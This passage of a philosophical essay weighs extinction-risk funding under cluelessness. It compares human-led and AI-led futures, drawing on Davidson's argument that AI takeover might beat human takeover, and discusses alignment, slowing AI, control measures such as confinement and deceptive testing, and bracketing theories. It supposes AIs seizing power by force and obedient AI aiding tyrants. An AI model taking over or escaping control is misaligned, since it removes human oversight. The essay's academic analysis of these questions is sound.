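Davidson starts with how humans and AI systems acquire their character. Evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it. Developers try to reward AI systems only for behaving well, and they can monitor those systems much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He finds current AI systems kinder and more honest than most people.

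But an AI that seizes power isn't a typical AI. Imagine scoring five possible human rulers by how well they would use the future, and getting −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Five possible AI rulers score −6, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The AIs are better on average, by 2 to 0. If only those below −1.5 would ever seize power, however, the human who does so scores −2 and the AI scores −6. Greater uncertainty about AI values can thus make an AI takeover worse even if AIs are better on average. (The scores are invented, but the reasoning is Davidson's.)

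Davidson qualifies this by arguing that whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate aims than on their willingness to cooperate and respect the law. Developers might give an AI good aims but fail to make it averse to pursuing them by force. In that case, the AI that scores 5 in the example might be the one that takes over. Davidson also thinks the humans most likely to seize power are unusually selfish, and that humans are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful.

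Davidson is less confident about future systems. Developers may train them mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward steady progress and good use of resources rather than kindness. He thinks such systems might waste much of the future if they took over, but would probably still create a lot of value by human standards.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Davidson's note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and judged human takeover probably better in expectation. The commenter also points out that the note's title says only "might".

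Neither conclusion determines the sign of H − A. Davidson compares AI takeover with human takeover, which is only one way a human-led future could go. Suppose a tyrant takes over in a share t of human-led futures, and these futures are worth −3 units while the rest are worth 5. Then H is 5 − 8t. If A is 1, an AI-led future is far better than a human tyranny, but a human-led future is still better on average as long as t is below one half.

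A also has to reflect that the AI killed everyone. An AI could take over and leave people alive, even comfortable. One that exterminated humanity probably cares little for at least one kind of conscious being, so A should be lower than the value of AI takeover in general.

### Futures full of suffering

An AI could cause enormous suffering without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour effectively. An AI that needed huge numbers of worker programs might give them something like pain for the same reason, and if it were indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason to look for a gentler method. How bad this could get depends partly on how simple a program can be and still suffer.

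If A is low enough, preventing an AI catastrophe is good even on a pessimistic view of humanity. If H is no lower than −2, A only has to be below −2 on every function. The view that AI-led futures are this bad therefore supports preventing a catastrophe more robustly than the view that they are worthless.

But it is hard to be confident that A is that low. Human-led futures may use the same worker programs, and humans are more likely than machines to hurt others on purpose. Many people have empathy, which should reduce the suffering in a human-led future, but a few malicious people could increase it. A small share of the resources might account for most of the suffering, as with deliberately created happiness.

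The foundation could reasonably include functions from several rows of the table, including some on which A is moderately good and H is bad. Its range for H − A will then include zero. To reach a verdict, it would have to compare what humans and AI systems would do with the same resources, which requires more than a view about whether either future is good.

### Whether the project lowers the risk

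The stipulated project certainly lowers the risk by one in a million. A real funder can't be certain that a project lowers it at all. If d varies between functions as well, the foundation has to multiply d by H − A on each one. Suppose it is sure that H − A is between 1 and 3 but thinks the project might raise the risk by half of one in a million. The possible results, in billions of lives, are these:

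| Effect on the risk | H − A = 1 | H − A = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by one in a million | +1 | +3 |
| Rises by half of one in a million | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Maximality no longer requires the project, even though human control is better on every function. (If H − A were negative, the project that backfired would do good.)

Here too, averaging first can give the wrong value, so the foundation should multiply the fall in risk by H − A within each scenario and then average the results. Suppose one function treats two scenarios as equally likely. In the first, AI companies are careful and adopt the project's research, the risk falls by two in a million, and H − A is 4. In the second, they ignore the research, the risk stays the same, and H − A is −2. Multiplying the average fall in risk, one in a million, by the average H − A, which is 1, gives a value of 1 billion lives. But the project changes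 the risk only in the first scenario, where it is worth 8 billion lives, so its expected value is 4 billion lives.

In his paper on the two charities, Mogensen considers efforts to prevent extinction in the near term, such as raising awareness of the dangers of AI or synthetic biology. He doubts that anyone has good evidence that these efforts work, and he doesn't expect such evidence to appear. Deliberate attempts to improve the whole future of civilisation arguably go back only to the Enlightenment, and their results unfold too slowly for us to observe. We therefore have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where people have tested them. He concludes that, before further study, we should be sceptical that maximality will oblige anyone to fund this work.

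One response is that we can learn something about d without waiting a million years. Researchers can test whether a training method makes an AI system deceive its users less often, and they can see whether companies adopt the method. This evidence is better than what we have about whether the future will be good. But a method that works on present systems may fail on much more capable ones, or may hide a problem without removing it, and the funder has to judge how likely that is.

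Another response appeals to the stakes. If H − A is at least 1 unit, the project beats saving 20,000 people as long as it lowers the risk by more than one in 50 billion, which is 50,000 times smaller than the stipulated reduction. So a lack of evidence about the size of the effect doesn't matter much, but the argument still depends on evidence about its direction, because under maximality a single function with a negative d is enough to prevent the project from being ranked as better.

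Such functions are not hard to motivate. Early warnings about powerful AI may have made more people want to build it. A new safety project may hire researchers away from a better one. Work that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more profitable and so speed up development of the next generation. A defender of the project can answer that people who try to lower a risk usually do, at least slightly, and can correct some mistakes as they go. Whether this is enough to exclude every negative value of d is a matter of judgment, and Mogensen's scepticism seems right as a default.

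However, his doubt suggests only that the foundation isn't obliged to fund the project. Funding it may still be permissible. His doubt also doesn't give the foundation a reason to prefer malaria nets, whose effect on extinction risk he finds just as unclear.

A more popular argument for acting under uncertainty relies on the level of the risk, which doesn't settle the sign of d or of H − A, although a higher risk may make larger reductions possible. People who live near a nuclear power station want it to have safety engineers even if they think an accident very unlikely. By analogy, the argument goes, anyone who can't rule out a substantial risk from AI should want some money spent on reducing it. But we already know that engineers make power stations safer and that a meltdown is worse than no meltdown, while the foundation is unsure of the corresponding claims about d and H − A.

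### Alignment, delay and the treatment of digital minds

Real projects can change the quality of the two futures as well as their probabilities. If a project lowers the risk from AI by d and raises the values of the two futures by small amounts ΔH and ΔA, its total value is approximately

d(H − A) + (1 − q)ΔH + qΔA.

Three kinds of work depend on different parts of this formula:

| Kind of work | Main uncertain quantities | What could reverse its value |
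|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | d, H − A | AI-led futures turn out better, or obedient AI helps tyrants |
| Slowing AI development | d, H − A, other extinction risks | The extra time is wasted, or another catastrophe comes first |
| Better treatment of digital minds | ΔH, ΔA | The rules backfire, or make AI harder to control |

The value of alignment research depends most directly on H − A, because its main aim is to keep humans in control. The research can also change the character of AI systems that escape control. Davidson suggests training AI programmers in simulated companies, with occasional checks on how they treat colleagues and customers. He thinks this would make the systems less likely to seize power and more likely to use it well if they did.

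Only the first effect depends on the sign of H − A. If the risk of extinction from AI is 10 per cent, the second effect, raising A by one millionth of 10¹⁶ lives, is worth 1 billion lives. Where H − A is −2, the first effect, lowering the risk by one in a million, is worth −2 billion lives, so the training does harm overall.

Alignment can also affect H through whom an aligned AI obeys, since an AI army that never refuses an order would be useful to a would-be tyrant. In the earlier example, where H is 5 − 8t, an increase of one in a million in t lowers H by 8 billion lives, or 7.2 billion after allowing for a 10 per cent risk of extinction. That is more than twice the gain from the project when H − A is 3. So an evaluator of alignment research needs to ask whose instructions the systems will follow.

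There is an option-value argument for alignment too. If humans keep control and later decide that an AI civilisation would be better, their aligned systems can help them create one. As with the option to stop a bad future, this option has value only if the people in charge would recognise the better future and choose it.

Slowing AI development needs its own estimate of d. A slower pace lowers the risk if researchers use the time to make systems safer or governments use it to set rules. It may raise the risk if careful developers slow down and careless ones catch up.

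For the long run, the delay itself costs little. In a future that lasts a billion years, starting a year later loses one billionth of the total, which is 4 million lives if H is 4. A cut of one in a million in the risk from AI is worth 3 billion if H − A is 3. (The costs to people now alive are larger by comparison, and they are one reason why the author of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* opposes long delays.)

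A slower pace also leaves more time for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to strike before advanced AI can help prevent it. Suppose slowing down lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one in a million and raises the risk from other causes by the same amount. The chance of a human-led future stays the same, so the value of that future doesn't affect the result. The policy only replaces some AI-led futures with empty ones, so its value is −A for each unit of probability moved. It loses 1 billion lives if A is 1 and gains 3 billion if A is −3.

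Work on the treatment of digital minds, such as standards for how companies may use them, is meant to improve the future rather than change who leads it. It mainly affects H, though it may also affect A if AI systems learn the same standards. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether such minds can suffer, whether the standards would help, and how long the standards would last. If the work does not change the risk, the signs of H and H − A do not matter.

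Treating AI systems better may also affect the risk of extinction. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. Developers confine AI systems, watch them constantly, deceive them in tests and retrain them when they have the wrong goals. Doing this to a person would be a serious wrong, but giving it up could make a dangerous system harder to catch.

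Suppose better standards raise H by 10 billion lives. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction from AI, the standards are worth 9 billion lives in expectation. If they also make AI harder to control, and H − A is 3, raising the risk by three in a million would cancel the whole benefit. If H − A is −2, the same rise would add another 6 billion lives. So if the standards affect control, a funder who turned to digital minds to avoid comparing human-led and AI-led futures would still have to compare them.

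## Moving from the ranking to a moral verdict

So far the foundation has ranked its options by how much good they do, counting everyone impartially. This ranking doesn't by itself determine what the foundation may do. People are sometimes free to choose the worse of two options, as when someone spends a bonus on a holiday instead of giving it away. They are also sometimes forbidden to choose the better one, as when a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for organs.

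### Four verdicts

An option is required if choosing anything else would be wrong, and impermissible if choosing it would be wrong. It is merely permissible if the foundation may choose it but doesn't have to. Its status is indeterminate if there is no fact of the matter about whether choosing it would be wrong.

In the choice between the cut in extinction risk and saving 20,000 people, the dividing line is 0.5000006, the credence at which the two are equally good. Impartial expected value then gives these verdicts on the cut:

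| Foundation's range | Maximality or E-admissibility | Supervaluational criterion | Rules that score each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above the line | Required | Required | Required |
| On both sides | Merely permissible | Indeterminate | Required or impermissible, depending on the scores |
| All below the line | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

With more options, the foundation can proceed as follows:

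1. List what the money could buy and value each option on every function.
2. If one option beats all the others on every function, impartial value requires it. If a single alternative beats an option on every function, impartial value forbids that option.
3. If several options are left, apply the chosen rule to them.
4. Ask whether anything outside the ranking, such as a right or a promise, changes the result.

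The last step matters most when the earlier ones leave the choice open.

"Merely permissible" and "indeterminate" are easy to confuse, partly because Mogensen describes an agent's preferences as indeterminate when the functions disagree. In such cases, the claim "the foundation prefers the cut to saving lives" is false on his version of maximality, but neither true nor false on a supervaluational version.

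Moving from a ranking to an obligation also requires a moral principle. Mogensen discusses one that the philosophers Theron Pummer and Joe Horton defend. Under this principle, people who give to charity should choose the charity that helps others most, even if they have no duty to give, unless they have good personal reasons to choose another. The principle would require the cut if the cut ranked higher. But the foundation's two options are unranked, so the principle doesn't favour either.

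MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley argue in *The moral case for long-term thinking* (2021) that we are morally required to try to improve humanity's long-term prospects, because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. The foundation will give its money away in any case, so it can't object that the sacrifice is too great. But it can't establish that the cut in extinction risk has a large benefit, because at a credence of 0.4 that the future is good, the cut does about 2 billion lives' worth of harm.

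### Permission to raise the risk

If the ranking doesn't require the foundation to lower the risk of extinction, it doesn't forbid the foundation to raise that risk either. Raising the risk by one in a million would be worth about plus 2 billion lives at a credence of 0.4 and minus 4 billion at 0.7. These are the values of an equal cut in the risk with the signs reversed. Maximality therefore permits both raising the risk and doing nothing.

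Maximality would even permit the act in place of saving 20,000 people, because at a credence of 0.4 the act does far more good. Whether an increase in extinction risk is good or bad at a given credence doesn't depend on its size, so the same reasoning would permit an act that was certain to kill everyone.

The midpoint rule and minimax regret forbid raising the risk here, but only because the foundation's range extends further above one half than below it. With a range of 0.3 to 0.6, both would require raising the risk.

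Giving the foundation a better option doesn't solve the problem. Helping survivors to recognise and end a bad future was worth between 2.7 and 5.4 billion lives, assuming it had no side effects. If the foundation could do only one of the two, maximality would therefore forbid raising the risk. But raising the risk might cost nothing, and the foundation could then do both. Doing both would be better than doing the better project alone on some functions and worse on others, so maximality would still permit raising the risk.

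A strict consequentialist who dislikes this result has to argue for a narrower range or a different decision rule. Greaves points out that cluelessness is a problem for non-consequentialists too, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. But non-consequentialists can also appeal to reasons that don't depend on the long run.

### Why raising the risk is still wrong

The most obvious reason is the constraint against killing. Raising the risk of extinction by one in a million exposes each of the 8 billion people alive to an added one in a million chance of death, and so kills 8,000 of them in expectation. The risk to each person is roughly that of a car journey of a few hundred miles. Drivers also impose small risks on strangers, but nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers have to take care. The people the foundation would endanger get nothing in return and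 haven't agreed to the risk.

Many people think such a constraint stops applying when enough is at stake. They might accept killing one person to save a million. At a credence of 0.4, raising the risk prevents a loss equal to 2 billion lives, which is about 250,000 times the number of people it kills. This might seem enough to override the constraint.

But overriding a constraint requires good reason to believe that doing so will bring about the benefit. The foundation doesn't have one, since at a credence of 0.7 the same act does 4 billion lives' worth of harm. So the range that prevents us from ranking raising the risk as better or worse also prevents the stakes from justifying it. Similarly, if a surgeon can't tell whether an operation is more likely to cure or to kill, she may not perform it on an unwilling patient, even though nothing shows that the patient would be better off without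 it.

This defence would be weaker if the foundation's whole range lay below one half, say from 0.3 to 0.45. Every function would then favour extinction, and the constraint would have to hold despite enormous expected benefits. Some people think it would, because they regard the prohibition on killing innocent people as absolute or nearly absolute.

People now alive can also object on their own behalf. Each would lose the rest of their life, and this complaint doesn't depend on what happens in a million years. Parents also have special duties to their children, and governments to their citizens.

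Mogensen retells a story that shows how such duties can hold even when we can't foresee the long run. As a boy, Johann Kühberger is said to have pulled the young Adolf Hitler out of the Danube. The rescue may have had terrible consequences, but Kühberger had a duty to the drowning child in front of him, and he could know this without any view about the next century.

### Whether the same reasons require lowering the risk

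The constraint against killing doesn't require the foundation to fund the cut in extinction risk, because if the foundation saves 20,000 people instead, it lets a risk continue that it didn't create. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, or a company that builds dangerous AI systems, does create the risk, so it has to make its work safe or stop, and doubting that the future will be good doesn't excuse it.

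The claims of living people give the foundation a reason to fund the cut in extinction risk, which saves 8,000 of them in expectation. But the foundation could instead save 20,000 people now, and they have claims too. If we add up the claims, theirs are greater.

Comparing claims one person at a time, as some people prefer, also favours the 20,000. The cut lowers each living person's chance of dying by one in a million. If the foundation knows only that the people it would save are among 200 million children at risk of malaria, each child's chance of dying falls by one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as much.

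A special duty could change this. A government might owe its own citizens protection against extinction even if the same money would save more people abroad, but the foundation has no such duty.

So these reasons forbid raising the risk without requiring the foundation to lower it. They seem to favour saving the 20,000, by a margin of 12,000 lives. But adding 12,000 lives to one of two unranked options doesn't normally settle the choice when the long-run effects could be worth billions of lives. Letting the smaller and clearer reasons decide therefore requires a justification for leaving out the larger ones.

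### Bracketing step by step

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the effects about which we are clueless and choosing by the rest. The simpler of their two theories, bottom-up bracketing, works like this:

1. Divide the world into beneficiaries. These can be people, short stretches of people's lives, or regions of space and time.
2. For each beneficiary, compare the two options on every probability function. If the functions disagree about which option is better for that beneficiary, set the beneficiary aside.
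3. Add up the values for everyone who remains, and compare the totals on every function.

They illustrate this with Mogensen's two charities. Donating nets is worth 10 to a child it saves from malaria, and granting a wish is worth 1 to another child. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The credence that resources will run out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor donates nets.

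The wish is then worth 6 in total, while the nets are worth anything from −60 to +15. Maximality permits choosing either. Bracketing sets future generations aside and compares 10 for the nets with 1 for the wish, so it favours the nets.

In the running case, suppose the foundation treats the long-term future as a single beneficiary. The functions differ on whether the cut is good for that beneficiary, so the foundation sets the long-term future aside. It then compares the 8,000 living people whom the cut saves in expectation with the 20,000 it could save instead. Bracketing therefore requires the foundation to save the 20,000.

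The cut would be the better option if it saved more than 20,000 of the 8 billion people alive, which means lowering the risk by more than 2.5 in a million. If we count years of life instead, and assume each child saved would live 60 more years and the average living person 50, the threshold rises to 3 in a million.

Real projects might reach this threshold. A commenter on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* notes that AI might soon kill many of the people who receive malaria nets, so setting the far future aside doesn't remove the whole case for reducing that risk. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would lower existential risk by at least 0.001 per cent. That is one in a million for every 100 million dollars, the same price as in the running case. At this price saving the 20,000 is still better, but a project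 that cut extinction risk 2.5 times as cheaply would match it. (Their estimate also covers catastrophes that leave people alive, so the reduction in extinction risk alone could be smaller.)

Bracketing also gives an impartial reason not to raise the risk of extinction. Once the foundation sets the long run aside, raising the risk by one in a million causes 8,000 deaths in expectation and has no benefit to offset them. But if an act that raised the risk by that much also saved 20,000 people now, bracketing would require it. Anyone who thinks this act would wrong the people it endangers needs a constraint in addition to bracketing.

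### Problems with bracketing

Bottom-up bracketing can choose an option that does less good whatever happens. Suppose the credence in rain runs from 0 to 1, and a donor has two options:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, if it rains | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| First, if it stays dry | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Second, if it rains | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Second, if it stays dry | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

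The functions disagree about which option is better for Ben and which is better for Cara, so bottom-up bracketing sets both people aside and picks the first option because it gives Ann 1 unit. But the second option does 9 units more good whatever the weather.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a theory they call top-down bracketing. It uses the largest groups whose totals can be compared, meaning groups to which no one can be added without making the comparison unclear. One option ranks higher than another if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. Here all three people form such a group, so the second option ranks higher. In the running case, both theories favour saving the 20,000, because the totals can't be clearly compared for any group that includes the long-term future.

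Bottom-up bracketing still has some appeal. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents it as a person-centred response to cluelessness, which fits the idea that each individual has a separate claim on us. But the case of Ann, Ben and Cara shows how serious the drawbacks of focusing on individuals can be.

Both theories depend on how we divide the beneficiaries. Suppose that on every one of the foundation's functions, survival benefits future humans by 1 unit of 10¹⁵ lives, while its value for digital minds ranges from −3 to +3 units across the functions. The total then runs from −2 to +4, as before.

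If the foundation divides the future into regions of space and time that contain both kinds of mind, it may be unclear in every region whether the cut in extinction risk does good or harm. In that case, the foundation sets the future aside and saves the 20,000. If it instead treats future humans and digital minds as separate beneficiaries, it sets aside only the digital minds. The cut is then worth a billion lives, and bracketing requires the foundation to choose it.

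The way beneficiaries are divided could also favour extinction. Suppose the only clear long-run effect is on farmed animals, and survival is worth −1 unit for them and anywhere from −1 to +5 for everyone else. If farmed animals count as a separate beneficiary, the cut in extinction risk is worth about minus a billion lives. Bracketing then requires the foundation to raise the risk if it can, even though the total value of survival still ranges from −2 to +4.

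Kollin and colleagues suggest that dividing the far future by region may work better than dividing it by person, because our choices affect who will exist and we usually can't identify future individuals. That would avoid some technical problems, but it doesn't show that regions are what matter morally. Most people care about regions only because of who lives in them. Until someone can justify one division over the others, this is a serious objection to using bracketing for extinction risk.

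Bracketing also ignores the effects that are probably most important. In the running case, it bases the choice on a difference of 12,000 lives and leaves out effects that could be worth 4 billion. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that unresolved reasons haven't cancelled out to leave a tie, so a further reason need not settle the choice.

Kollin and colleagues answer that this assumes a particular account of how reasons combine. On bottom-up bracketing, a beneficiary for whom the comparison is unclear provides no reason either way. This position is coherent, but someone who doesn't already hold it needs an argument for it. Their main argument is that bracketing, especially the top-down kind, gives common-sense verdicts in cases of cluelessness. That argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks cluelessness gives us grounds to doubt those verdicts.

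The weight that bracketing gives the future can also change abruptly. When the lower end of the foundation's range is 0.4, the long-term future has no influence on the decision. If the lower end rose to 0.5000007, top-down bracketing would count the long-term future in full and require the cut, almost entirely because of that future.

With three options, bracketing can rank them in a circle. Suppose again that the credence in rain runs from 0 to 1, and that the options affect two people:

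| Option | First person | Second person, if it rains | Second person, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for the second person, so A beats B because it gives the first person an extra unit. B beats C for the same reason. But C is clearly better than A for the second person and has the higher total in any weather, so C beats A and the ranking is circular.

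A donor who starts with A and foresees a series of trades could end up with a slightly worse version of A. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first discard any plan that a comparison of total value would give the donor a reason to abandon, then apply bracketing to the rest. They aren't confident that this is the best solution, and they suspect that it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that would clarify an effect that bracketing set aside. That would be a drawback for the foundation, because research on whether the future will be good provides this kind of information.

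### What Greaves and MacAskill reply

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* defends longtermism both as a claim about how good our options are and as a claim about what we ought to do. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) include it in their collection *Essays on Longtermism*. The 2021 version responds to five worries about cluelessness: simple cluelessness, unawareness, imprecision, arbitrariness and ambiguity aversion.

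On simple cluelessness, Greaves and MacAskill follow Greaves's earlier paper but add that large donations differ from trivial choices because they aim at a particular result. Efforts to make AI safer may fail, but it would be too pessimistic to insist that they are at least as likely to backfire as to succeed.

They also think unawareness requires no deep change to expected value theory. A model can include a "catchall" state that covers every possibility nobody has thought of. Failing to think of the best options wouldn't count against longtermism, because their argument needs only a lower limit on how much good we can do for the far future.

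They take no position on whether rational people may or must have imprecise credences, but they doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision would defeat their argument. They don't think a reasonable representor contains even one probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100, though they admit that this is less clear than the corresponding claim about a precise credence.

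Kollin and colleagues consider this confidence unjustified. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that attempts to prevent catastrophes can easily backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for example, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. These examples cast doubt on whether a project lowers the risk, but the running case assumes that it does.

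At a credence of 0.4 that the future is good, the foundation's cut in extinction risk is worth minus 2,000 lives per 100 dollars. Extending Greaves and MacAskill's claim to this cut would therefore mean ruling out every credence up to about one half, and evidence that AI safety work succeeds can't rule those out.

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for known odds that people show with Ellsberg's urn. According to the forum post *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that it doesn't undermine their claim about where most of the value lies. Ambiguity aversion could still count against the cut. An ambiguity-averse foundation might save the 20,000, or look for another way to help the far future, one whose value is less uncertain.

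The paper also argues that risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism, because the projects it discusses make catastrophes less likely. This argument doesn't apply to reducing extinction risk when it is uncertain whether the future would be good or bad overall. Survival could then lead to an enormous gain or an enormous loss, while extinction has a fixed value of zero, so a sufficiently risk-averse person could prefer extinction.

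Greaves and MacAskill accept that if continued civilisation would be bad in expectation, reducing extinction risk would no longer be good in expectation. They defend longtermism on the grounds that it can recommend other projects. In the AI scenarios they discuss, a civilisation lasts a long time whatever we do, and work on AI can make that civilisation better even if it would still be worse than no civilisation at all.

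That reply defends longtermism but not reducing extinction risk, which determines whether there will be a human future at all. If an AI civilisation would replace humanity, the verdict depends on how the two compare. The reply also addresses only the case where the future's expected value is negative, whereas the foundation has a range of expected values, some positive and some negative.

They also suggest helping the far future by paying for research or investing the money until a better opportunity appears. They think a well-designed fund could last, since even a 90 per cent chance of misuse over a century amounts to only about 2 per cent a year. Maximality permits the foundation to do this, but people it could have saved would die while it waited. Even with a larger fund, its successors would face the same choice about extinction risk unless they could narrow the range until it lay on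 one side of the break-even point.
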